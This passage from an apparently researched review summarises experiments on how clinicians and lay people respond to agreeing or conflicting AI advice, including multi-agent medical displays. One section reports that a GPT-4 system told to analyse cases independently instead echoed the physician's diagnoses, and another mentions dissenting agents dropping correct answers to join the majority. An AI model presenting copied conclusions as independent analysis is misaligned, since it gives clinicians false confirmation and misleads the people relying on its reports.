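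The pattern is the same with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that people working with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = +0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better ($g$ = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data with only limited human checking, so individual figures may be wrong. In medicine, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone.

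These averages make it hard to expect a clinician's review to improve on a strong model, but they apply less directly to conflicts, which are not average cases. When three agents in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues split two to one, the majority was right only 61% of the time with one of the models. A physician who is less accurate than the system overall could still be more accurate in those cases, and the results for stronger humans would then be the relevant ones. She could also find those cases unusually hard. Which of these is true depends on the patients and the specialty, so a hospital would have to measure the accuracy of both the clinician and the system on the conflicts alone.

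Practice with feedback might also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as feedback on outcomes. When participants received both explanations and feedback, people working with AI tended to do better than either people or AI alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. Because this compares different studies, other differences in their design may explain the results.

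Clinicians who resolve conflicts may get little useful feedback. Whether the woman restarts her anticoagulant today or waits, she will probably have neither a stroke nor a serious bleed in the next four weeks. Her physician would need to follow many similar patients to learn which agent gives better advice about timing. A conflict over a fact in the patient's record is easier to learn from.

### A warning made from other models' ratings

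A second trial by the Pakistani team comes closer to a conflict display. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. According to Veeva's registry entry for the trial, three models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the numerical rating was the average of the three.

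The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is evidence that low confidence ratings from other models can help physicians deal with wrong advice, even when shown only as a colour and a number. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light, because the same group also saw the benchmark accuracy. Averaging can also hide a conflict between models, since two high confidence ratings and one very low one could have the same average as three moderate ones.

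The planted errors probably made the raters' job easier too. The researchers chose these errors, so the three models had no particular tendency to share them, whereas models from different companies often share errors that arise naturally. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which could be expected to miss many of ChatGPT-5.1's own mistakes. If all three raters shared an error, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and have less reason to check it than if there were no light.

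## Experiments with non-clinicians given conflicting AI advice

In these experiments, lay people predicted strangers' incomes, judged the prices of used cars or decided whether a film review was favourable. The experiments are useful because the researchers varied whether AI outputs agreed, which researchers who study clinicians have rarely done. The results show how agreement and disagreement affect people's willingness to follow advice, but not how large the effects would be in a clinic, because a physician knows far more about her patients than a crowdworker knows about a stranger's income, and may respond differently to several options.

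### Panels of one, three and five AIs

In Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), each of 348 crowdworkers predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. For each of 50 cases, participants made a first prediction, read advice and reasons from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, compared with 64% for the participants' first predictions.

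In two of the three tasks, participants were more accurate with advice from three AIs than with advice from one. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On the speed-dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

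Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that five AIs did not help because people struggled with close splits, but shared errors could also explain the result. If five advisers were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right in 84% of cases, compared with 78% for three. But these AIs were small decision trees all trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped.

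The participants' first predictions make it possible to measure both correct adherence and corrective override. In the table, "advice" means the majority answer of a panel of three.

| Task | Panel | Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Split two to one | 46% | 60% |
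| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Split two to one | 31% | 75% |
| Speed dates | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Speed dates | Split two to one | 37% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a correct answer, but also less likely to give up a wrong one. In panels of five, one dissenter made people significantly less likely to switch to the majority's answer in the reoffending and speed-date tasks. It did not significantly increase corrective override in any task, perhaps because few cases combined a correct first answer with a wrong majority of that size.

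When five AIs split three to two, participants were no more accurate after reading the advice than before. Their confidence also fell significantly in two of the three tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba describe this as confusion, and one participant with a panel of three wrote, "Sometimes the three AIs disagreed, and it confused me." However, ratings of confusion and of how much the AIs eased the burden of deciding did not differ significantly between panel sizes. A three-to-two majority is also weak evidence, so people might have gained little from it even if they had understood it.

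Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the advice had helped. When AI panels of three disagreed, participants became less confident in all three tasks, although their final answers were more accurate than their first ones. A clinician who feels less sure after seeing conflicting advice may therefore be making a better decision.

Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some panels faces, names and a conversational tone, which changed neither accuracy nor reliance. They did not test professional titles such as "cardiologist".

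### Agreement persuades even when it carries no information

Participants had some reason to trust unanimous panels, which tended to be right more often than divided ones. The panel experiment therefore can't distinguish sensible use of agreement from undue trust in it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed so that the two can be distinguished.

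Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. The AI model GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times: from photographs, from data such as age and mileage, and from both together. The third assessment served as the overall advice. Half the participants saw only this advice, and the other half also saw the two separate assessments, or "parts". The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, both when the parts agreed and when they conflicted.

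| Cars | Measure | Parts hidden | Parts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts agree | Correct adherence | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Parts agree | Corrective override | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Parts conflict | Correct adherence | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Parts conflict | Corrective override | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the parts agreed, showing them made people more willing to follow the advice, whether or not it was right. Each group made 240 decisions about cars on which the parts agreed and the advice was wrong. The group that saw only the overall advice caught 90 of these errors (37.5%), and the group that saw the parts caught 60 (25%). This drop is close to the fall in vigilance from 40% to 25% that cancelled the benefit of a second model in the worked example.

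Accuracy on these cars still rose by 3.8 percentage points. The advice was right three times as often as it was wrong, so people gained more from accepting good advice than they lost by missing errors. Measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the decline in error detection.

Equal accuracy matters because AI advice is usually less reliable when its sources conflict. If people then follow it less, they may be reacting to the displayed conflict or to a harder case. People who follow it more when its sources agree may have noticed that the advice is better. With accuracy fixed at 75%, agreement gave participants no information about whether the advice was right, so the cars they saw can't have justified the effect that agreement had on them.

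The same design prevents the experiment from showing how people treat conflicts that do predict errors. Participants lost nothing by ignoring the conflicts, because the advice was equally reliable with and without them. In the worked example with 60 shared errors, by contrast, the first model is wrong in half the conflicts and in only 6.5% of the cases where the models agree. People might learn to respond to such a difference if they found out which answers had been wrong, but Mishra and colleagues gave no feedback. In their experiment, seeing a conflict did not by itself make people more alert.

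Even that result is uncertain. The figures for wrong advice come from eight cars on which the parts agreed and eight on which they conflicted, so a few unusual cars could have affected them considerably. The sample was also too small to rule out a change of several percentage points in the share of errors people caught when the parts conflicted. Mishra and colleagues did not record whether participants looked at the parts, so some may never have noticed the conflict. They collected ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration but do not report them, so it is unclear whether the extra information made the task more tiring.

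Half the participants in each group also received written explanations. These raised accuracy by about three percentage points, again because people followed more of the correct advice, but they did not help people catch errors. They could hardly have helped resolve a conflict, since each part's explanation covered only that part's evidence and the researchers did not allow the overall explanation to mention that the parts differed.

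Watching AI agents come to agree may be persuasive too. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed factual statements and policy questions with three AI agents over four rounds. On the factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them, and least when one agent opposed them and two took their side. This comparison can't isolate the effect of unanimity, because the number of opposing agents also differed.

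In a third group, only one agent opposed the participant at first, and the other two joined it in later rounds. By the end, these participants gained more confidence on the factual statements than those who faced a lone opponent throughout. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual convergence can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information has not changed. They did not measure whether participants' opinions became more accurate.

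Agents in medical systems converge similarly. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, lone dissenting agents often adopted the majority's answer even when their own had been right. A clinician watching this on a display such as MDTRoom could mistake it for growing evidence. Some of Lee and Lee's participants instead became suspicious when agents changed position without explanation. Lee and Lee propose briefly recording why each agent changed its position, which could help a clinician tell whether the agent had found new evidence or just adopted the majority's answer.

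They also suggest showing when agents share sources or reuse the same evidence. That may not stop people from overvaluing agreement. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after the researchers told them that only independent support should count.

### Earlier experiments on second opinions

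*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found nearly the opposite pattern. In its first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15. One group saw only the AI's answer. Three other groups also saw a second opinion from another crowdworker, which matched the AI's answer on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

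People in all three groups that received second opinions followed the AI less. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers but rejected more of its correct ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Lu and colleagues also modelled how people responded to individual reviews. Their estimates, converted here into probabilities for a typical participant, are for the group whose second opinions matched the AI most often.

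| What the participant saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 87% | 79% |
| AI answer and a second opinion that agreed | 83% | 71% |
| AI answer and a second opinion that disagreed | 67% | 55% |

Disagreement greatly reduced reliance on both right and wrong answers, while agreement did not increase it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is. Across all the reviews, this group accepted wrong answers 12.0 percentage points less often than people who saw only the AI's answer, and rejected correct ones 6.1 points more often. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, second opinions with these effects improve accuracy only when

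$$12.0\,(1-a) > 6.1\,a$$

The AI would therefore have to be right in fewer than 66% of cases. With an AI right in 90% of cases, the same shifts would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. This assumes that people would react to second opinions the same way regardless of the AI's accuracy, which they might not. A more accurate AI would probably also conflict less often with a competent second adviser.

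In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues labelled some of the second opinions as coming from another AI model. The label did not significantly change how much people relied on the first AI. This makes the result more relevant to conflicts between AI agents, but crowdworkers had written all the second opinions, and a real second model might have made different mistakes.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw second opinions only if they asked for them. Between 34% and 39% of those who had the option used it at least once. The 31 people who did so and whose second opinions usually matched the AI accepted 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people without the option. They did not reject significantly more correct answers. This result is promising, but the comparison was small and exploratory. These people were not very good at judging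 when they needed help, since they asked for a second opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

In the first experiment, participants also took significantly longer when the second opinions often disagreed with the AI. But they spent only about five to eight seconds on each 280- to 300-word review, so most can't have read the reviews in full. The extra time is therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to weigh a serious conflict.

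In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) studied the effect of showing people reasons for both possible answers. They asked 178 people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones with help from a model that was wrong on eight of the 20 reviews. Some saw the model's prediction with the words that supported it highlighted. Others also saw the opposite prediction from a second model, with the words that supported that prediction highlighted.

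People who saw the second model's argument accepted significantly fewer of the first model's wrong predictions. They also accepted wrong predictions less often than people who saw a single model's evidence for and against, so the effect did not come only from having more to read. But accuracy did not change significantly. If it stayed exactly the same, people rejected one more correct prediction for each extra error they caught.

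The two models conflicted on all 20 reviews, so the experiment can't show how people respond when models agree. Participants who saw both models might also have noticed that the second always contradicted the first, which would be unusual in a hospital.

### Why the results differ

Disagreement lowered reliance on the AI in Lu and colleagues' film-review experiment but had no detectable effect on the car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. This may be because a conflict was a better sign of error in the film-review experiment. The published agreement rates make it possible to check this.

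| Second opinions matched the AI on | AI wrong when they agreed | AI wrong when they conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| 77% of reviews | 20% | 43% |
| 51% of reviews | 23% | 27% |
| 30% of reviews | 22% | 26% |

Conflicts were a useful warning of AI errors only in the first row, but people relied less on the AI in all three groups. The difference between the two experiments therefore can't be due only to how well conflicts predicted errors. Even in the first row, the AI was right in 57% of the conflicts, so someone who always sided with the second opinion would have done worse than someone who always followed the AI.

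The way the conflict was presented is a more plausible explanation. Film reviewers saw two separate, conflicting answers. Car buyers saw an overall recommendation from a system that had considered both the photographs and the data. When its assessments of the two conflicted, the overall recommendation always matched one of them, so buyers saw two assessments that agreed and one that didn't. They could reasonably assume that the system had already resolved the conflict.

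In medicine, recommendations shown side by side resemble the film-review experiment, and a merged answer with the dissent noted resembles the car experiment. If the form of the conflict explains the results, a physician who reads "restart in two weeks, but the gastroenterology agent advised waiting four" may largely ignore the gastroenterology agent's advice. If she saw the recommendations side by side, she would be more likely to doubt the first agent, even when it was right.

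The participants also put in different amounts of effort. Mishra and colleagues made people spend at least 20 seconds on each car, so they had time to form their own view. Even with the parts hidden, people caught somewhat more errors on cars where the parts conflicted, although this difference could be due to chance. They may have learned little new from the display. The film reviewers had barely read the text, so they had less to rely on besides the two answers.

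Agreement may have increased reliance only among the car buyers partly because their experiment had a lower starting level of reliance. People who saw only the AI's answer followed it much more often in the film-review experiment, which left less room there for agreement to raise reliance. None of these studies varied the form of the conflict, the effort and the starting level of reliance separately, so how much each factor contributed remains unknown.

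People's ability to check AI answers may also matter. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes 16 people who answered factual questions with ChatGPT. When they noticed inconsistencies in its answers, they often asked further questions. One participant saw ChatGPT give two different years for Tesla's first car, checked the details over three more exchanges, and reached the right answer. In a larger follow-up experiment, cited by Mishra and colleagues, inconsistent explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers in particular.

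A person can look up which of two conflicting dates is correct, but has nothing so definite to check when the advice is "reasonable" versus "overpriced." Likewise, a physician who sees only "restart" and "wait" may have no better way to choose than the car buyers had.

### Showing the parts only when they conflict

Mishra and colleagues suggest that a system could show its separate assessments only when they conflict. This would hide the agreement that made people less likely to catch errors, while still showing them conflicts that may signal an error.

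In their own data, however, the warning had no effect. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, a conflict-only display would produce the same results as a display that never showed the parts. It would restore corrective override from 25.0% to 37.5% when the parts agreed, but lose the 3.8-point gain in accuracy. That trade may be right where missed errors are especially harmful, but it is harder to justify where the AI is much more reliable than its user and the main problem is that people reject good advice.

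Hiding agreement may not remove its influence either. The car buyers who saw only the overall advice had no reason to think the system had compared anything, but a physician who knows that her system displays conflicts would soon learn that an answer without one means the agents agreed. This could reassure her in the same way as visible agreement. None of these experiments tested a conflict-only display.

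Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the idea works only if conflicts predict errors, and that people may need help interpreting them. They propose telling people how reliable the advice is when the parts conflict, or explaining why the parts differ. Lee and Lee suggest asking users to justify their decision when agents converge quickly, but note that this adds mental effort and should depend on the stakes.

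When AI agents disagree about a fact, such as whether an ulcer has healed, a hospital could check past cases against the record and tell the physician how often each agent had been right. It could not score the agents on when to restart an anticoagulant without an agreed correct answer, so for that decision an explanation of why they differ would be more useful to the physician.

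## Experiments with clinicians given several options, an abstention or a comparison

Three experiments gave clinicians something other than a single AI answer to accept or reject. In one, physicians saw several possible treatments. In another, the AI sometimes withheld its answer and told the clinician so. In the third, the AI compared its analysis with the clinician's. Each design resembles part of a conflict display, and the clinicians knew far more about their cases than the film reviewers and car buyers did about theirs. But none put two AI agents in conflict, so the evidence is relevant but indirect.

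### Several treatments from one model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that often lowers blood pressure. Doctors can raise it with intravenous fluid or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, so the choice is hard when a patient also has a weak heart or failing kidneys. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to make this choice in four to six complex cases based on real patients.

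All the advice came from one model. For each patient, it looked up 100 similar past patients, grouped them by treatment, and calculated what share of each group had died in hospital. It then ranked 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressors by that share.

One group of physicians saw only the top-ranked treatment. A second group saw that treatment and one or two others with low estimated mortality. A third group saw one to three treatments to avoid, those with the highest estimated mortality. Each physician also decided one case without AI. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case, and a choice counted as optimal if no other treatment had a higher rating.

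| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Among the three formats, only the difference between one recommendation and options to avoid was statistically significant. No format differed significantly from no AI, though the single recommendation came close ($p = 0.077$). In Sivaraman and colleagues' preregistered analysis, which used the experts' full seven-point ratings, the same difference was barely significant ($p = 0.049$).

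Earlier research had suggested the opposite, that several options would leave physicians more room to reason for themselves. The trials that Sivaraman and colleagues cite for this include *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, in which 402 physicians saw either one appropriate alternative treatment or several. Because all the alternatives were appropriate, it could not test whether a list of options helps physicians avoid a bad treatment.

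In the sepsis experiment, listing treatments increased physicians' use of them by a similar amount whether the treatments were good or poor. When the AI listed poor options, physicians chose one of them in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% without AI.

Some physicians also disliked the list. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Of the 158 who left comments, six complained of confusion or discomfort over divergent options, five of them in the options-to-consider group. Eight, none of whom had seen the single recommendation, said the AI added to their burden. These numbers are small, and usability ratings did not differ significantly between formats. The researchers did not measure workload with a questionnaire such as NASA-TLX or report decision times for each format.

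The complaint resembles the confusion some crowdworkers reported when Tsuchiya and Baba showed them divided AI panels. But a divided list may have accurately reflected these cases. Three physicians in the options group took it to mean that there was no right answer, and the experts had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments because their ratings differed by more than three points.

As evidence about displays of conflicting recommendations, the sepsis study is limited mainly because all the options came from one model using one set of past patients. The physicians saw treatments with similar estimated mortality but no reasons they could check. A cardiology agent and a gastroenterology agent would each give a reason for their recommendation, which the physician could check against the chart. These reasons might make opposing recommendations more useful, or they might only add reading time.

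### Whether divergent options mark doubtful cases

Before the experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues tested the model on the records of 6,928 past patients. They estimated how the patients would have fared under the model's recommendations, using a score that combined survival with changes in organ failure. Overall, the model's recommendations scored better than the doctors' actual decisions.

The model's advantage over the doctors disappeared in patients for whom its plausible treatments were very different, such as extra fluid and a diuretic, which removes fluid. For these patients the model scored slightly worse than the doctors, though the difference could be due to chance. The drop in its advantage compared with other patients was statistically significant. Severe illness alone did not produce a similar drop.

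This supports the claim that disagreement points to cases where AI advice needs a closer look, and it is better evidence than the interviews with users of conflict displays because it comes from patient records. However, about 40% of the patients fell into this group, because their plausible treatments diverged in at least a fifth of the four-hour periods the model assessed. Warnings on that many patients would give an intensive care doctor a lot to review.

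### Advice adaptation

Physicians who saw one recommendation chose well in 56.3% of decisions, whereas following it every time would have led to good choices in only 31.8%. They did not simply ignore it, since they chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they had no AI. This increase was similar for good and poor advice.

They chose neighbouring treatments at different rates. A neighbouring treatment matched the recommendation on either fluid or vasopressors and was one step away on the other.

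| Quality of the recommendation | Chose a neighbouring treatment, no AI | Chose a neighbouring treatment, with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

More physicians settled for a treatment close to the recommended one when the advice was poor than when it was good. With poor advice, these nearby treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away. Sivaraman and colleagues use the term *advice adaptation* for cases where a physician receives advice that conflicts with her own plan, reconsiders the case and moves towards the advice without fully accepting it. Physicians often kept the recommended amount of fluid but changed the vasopressors.

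In one case, a 63-year-old woman had sepsis from a kidney infection. The recommendation made physicians 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan, in which they would start a vasopressor only if fluid did not work. The model could not have recommended this plan, because none of its 12 treatments was conditional.

The physicians' own accounts fit this explanation. Those who saw one recommendation were more likely than the other groups to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. One said they felt as if someone "was watching over me judging my decision".

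A less flattering explanation is also possible. In these cases, most of the poor recommendations were one step away from an optimal treatment, so a physician who compromised between her own plan and the AI's could have chosen that treatment without much thought. If the AI had recommended something far from any sensible treatment, compromising would have made her decision worse. Sivaraman and colleagues also added the analysis of neighbouring treatments after collecting the data, and it rests on six cases. The increase in neighbouring treatments after poor advice was not significant by itself ($p = 0.09$), although the contrast between good and poor advice was.

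If adaptation is real, the options on an adjudication display can affect what physicians decide. The physician whose patient had a bleeding ulcer might decide to restart the anticoagulant in two weeks if the blood count holds steady, which neither agent recommended. A display with only two buttons, "restart now" and "wait four weeks", would discourage that decision. The sepsis physicians, by contrast, could choose any of 14 to 16 treatments, whatever advice they saw.

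The result also gives some support to showing a merged answer first, since a single recommendation seems easier to react to than a list. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting the physician open further options. They also suggest marking complex cases and presenting advice differently in those cases. The experiment tested neither design, and the difference between one recommendation and several options could be due to chance ($p = 0.14$).

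### When the AI abstains

A system could also respond to a conflict by showing no recommendation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested what clinicians do when an AI withholds an answer and tells them so. Developers often estimate the benefit of such a system by assuming that clinicians then decide as they would have without AI.

The experiment involved 259 clinicians, mostly physicians but also some physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep up with the body's needs. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each contributing, and then chose treatments. A patient could have all three or none.

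The first three cases had no AI input. For the other six, an AI model scored each condition from 0 to 100. Jabbour and colleagues had selected 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and only about 10% of those 28 were correct. Half the clinicians saw these predictions displayed like any others. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place, along with the model's scores for the patient's remaining conditions. The table covers only those 28 predictions.

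| | No AI | Mostly wrong prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Treatment accuracy | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Missed diagnoses, among conditions present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, among conditions absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Abstention removed most of the harm to diagnostic accuracy. But clinicians made fewer false diagnoses and missed more diagnoses than they did without AI. Missed diagnoses rose by seven percentage points, or 18% in relative terms, which could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35% in relative terms, a statistically significant increase.

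Clinicians may have read the message as a hint that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this by having clinicians answer a question, before they saw any abstentions, to confirm that a deferral was not a judgment about the patient. Another possible explanation is that the visible scores drew attention to the other conditions. Clinicians rated cases with an abstention as slightly harder than cases without AI (1.27 versus 1.17 on a four-point scale).

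Less training seemed to make clinicians more vulnerable to wrong predictions, which lowered the diagnostic accuracy of physician assistants and nurse practitioners from 72% to 51% and that of physicians from 65% to 59%. Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference between the groups for significance because the groups were too small.

### What a warning without answers might do

If the anticoagulant system displays only "the agents disagree", the message is much like an abstention, and the experiment suggests that the physician would not treat it as neutral. If she reads it as "the case for restarting is weak", she will leave the drug off, and her patient will remain unprotected against stroke. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians erred in the same direction, towards leaving a condition untreated. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy could miss such a shift.

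A warning shown without the predictions also hides any correct ones. In the experiment, nearly all the withheld predictions were wrong because the researchers had selected them that way, but when two agents conflict, one of them may well be right.

The experiment's figures allow a rough estimate of when hiding an answer is worthwhile. Replacing the mostly wrong predictions with an abstention raised diagnostic accuracy by eight percentage points, from 56% to 64%. On the other 107 predictions, which were right 91% of the time, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by five points, from 80% to 85%. Hiding those answers would presumably lose the five points. If a share $w$ of the hidden answers is wrong, hiding them improves accuracy when

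$$8w > 5(1-w)$$

That means more than about 38% of the hidden answers must be wrong. In the worked example with two equally accurate models, the first model is wrong in half the conflicts, so a bare warning would beat showing that model's answer alone by only about 1.5 points. With one of the models Nguyen and colleagues tested, the majority answer was wrong in 39% of two-to-one splits, which is very close to the break-even point. The estimate treats each set of predictions as entirely right or entirely wrong, and assumes that when a correct answer is hidden, clinicians perform as they would without AI. They might do worse, since the abstentions in the experiment led them to miss more treatments.

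Showing both answers with reasons could avoid suggesting that there is nothing to treat, because the physician would see that one agent recommends the drug. Jabbour and colleagues did not test that format, and the sepsis experiment gives some reason for caution, since physicians in it were drawn to whatever treatments were listed.

### An AI that compares its analysis with the clinician's

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, used a display that set the physician's opinion beside the AI's and pointed out where they differed. The trial therefore concerns disagreement between clinician and AI, but it is still useful here because a display of conflicting AI recommendations would have to present a similar comparison.

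Everett and colleagues assigned seventy American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, to one of two ways of working with a version of GPT-4. The model had special instructions for collaborating with clinicians, and each physician diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour.

In the second-opinion group, physicians first worked on the case with ordinary sources such as PubMed. They each wrote down three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently, then list each diagnosis with a short critique and note whether the physician, the AI or both had suggested it. Physicians could discuss the list with the AI before revising their answers.

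In the first-opinion group, the physician saw the AI's analysis before writing anything. The comparison was available afterwards if she wanted it.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups using AI scored significantly higher than physicians using ordinary sources. The three-point difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher ($p = 0.026$).

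This result doesn't fit well with Xu and colleagues' advice that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. One possible reason is that the AI in this trial did better on the cases than unaided physicians, so being influenced by it usually helped. Seeing a weaker AI's answer first might do more harm than good.

In the second-opinion group, the AI's input raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, or about 8% of cases. Even with the comparison, the AI led some physicians to worse answers.

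The trial cannot show how much the comparison contributed, because every group that saw the AI's analysis also had access to the comparison. The group for which it was optional did at least as well. In 10% of the second-opinion cases, the system failed to display the comparison. The 75% baseline also comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers, so some of that group's improvement could have come from looking at the case twice.

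Everett and colleagues credit the design because an earlier trial of plain GPT-4, using the same cases, found no significant benefit for physicians. But experience with generative AI may explain part of the difference, since 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used it, compared with 8% in the new one.

The trial also does not show that AI reduced effort. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 seconds when it went second, a difference that was not significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the average for AI going second rose to 723 seconds and the difference became significant. They did not report how long the cases took without AI.

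In one example of productive checking, the AI stated that a patient had a fever, and a physician objected that the case did not say so. The patient's temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and the AI conceded the point. The physician could settle the disagreement because she could see the temperature.

### How the physician's answers changed the AI's

The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but the trial's facilitator saw signs in the transcripts that it was not doing so. Everett and colleagues then checked a sample of 29 cases from each group, matched by patient.

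All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had not. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample came from only two of the six patients, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss. In a later analysis of data from the trial, Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o. The share of its answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 8% to 79% after it received the clinician's reasoning.

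This undermines the most reassuring part of the comparison, the diagnoses listed as coming from both the physician and the AI. Such agreement might look like independent confirmation when the AI had taken the diagnosis from the physician. It is a form of the false consensus that Zhu and colleagues found among agents, but here one of the parties is the physician.

The same thing could happen in a multi-agent system. If the physician writes in the chart that she is inclined to wait four weeks, and both agents then read the chart, the cardiology agent may drop its recommendation to restart now. The display would show no conflict, and she would mistake her own opinion for that of two specialists. To keep the physician and the agents from influencing each other's first answers, the system could run the agents before she records her view and show her their answers only afterwards. Everett and colleagues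 did not test this arrangement.

### No trial of clinicians choosing between AI systems

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial in which clinicians resolved conflicts between the outputs of two separate AI systems. The proportion of these conflicts that clinicians resolve correctly, $r$ in the worked example, therefore remains unmeasured.

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* used materials similar to those an experiment of this kind would need. Three AI programs and two radiologists assessed 3,902 brain scans for bleeding. None of them found any in 3,517 scans. A further review of the other 385 confirmed bleeding in 176 and ruled it out in 209. The AI programs had detected eight bleeds that both radiologists missed.

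The study shows that several AI systems can catch errors that two human readers miss, and that sorting out their findings takes work. It does not show how well a clinician chooses between conflicting programs, because the further review was used to establish the correct answers. It also could not measure errors shared by all five readers, since a bleed that every radiologist and program missed would be among the 3,517 scans that nobody reviewed again.

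Koh and colleagues ran the nearest study with practising clinicians, in which 22 psychiatry clinicians compared a multi-agent system with a single agent. Both systems used records of everyday behaviour, such as sleep, movement and phone use, to predict how a patient's symptoms would develop. Each clinician read two reports from each system and rated them out of seven.

| Rating | Single agent | Multi-agent system |
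|---|---|---|
| Helped identify other interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 |
| Gave grounds for challenging the assessment | 4.45 | 5.07 |
| Helped separate what to trust from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 |
| Helped set priorities | 4.95 | 5.02 |
| Amount and organisation of information | 4.70 | 4.50 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. Clinicians felt better able to question the multi-agent system, but not to decide what to deal with first. Kuai and colleagues found a similar benefit with MDTRoom, but neither study scored the clinicians' decisions.

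Koh and colleagues also tested the software without the agent that combines and reviews the others' assessments. This version caught 137 of 295 cases in which a patient was about to deteriorate, while the full system caught 118. But it raised false alarms in 20.7% of the cases that stayed stable, compared with 14.4% for the full system. It therefore gave 19 more correct warnings and about 130 more false ones, or nearly seven extra false alarms for each extra deterioration caught. A clinician who saw the agents' separate assessments would have to dismiss most of those false alarms to benefit from the extra warnings.

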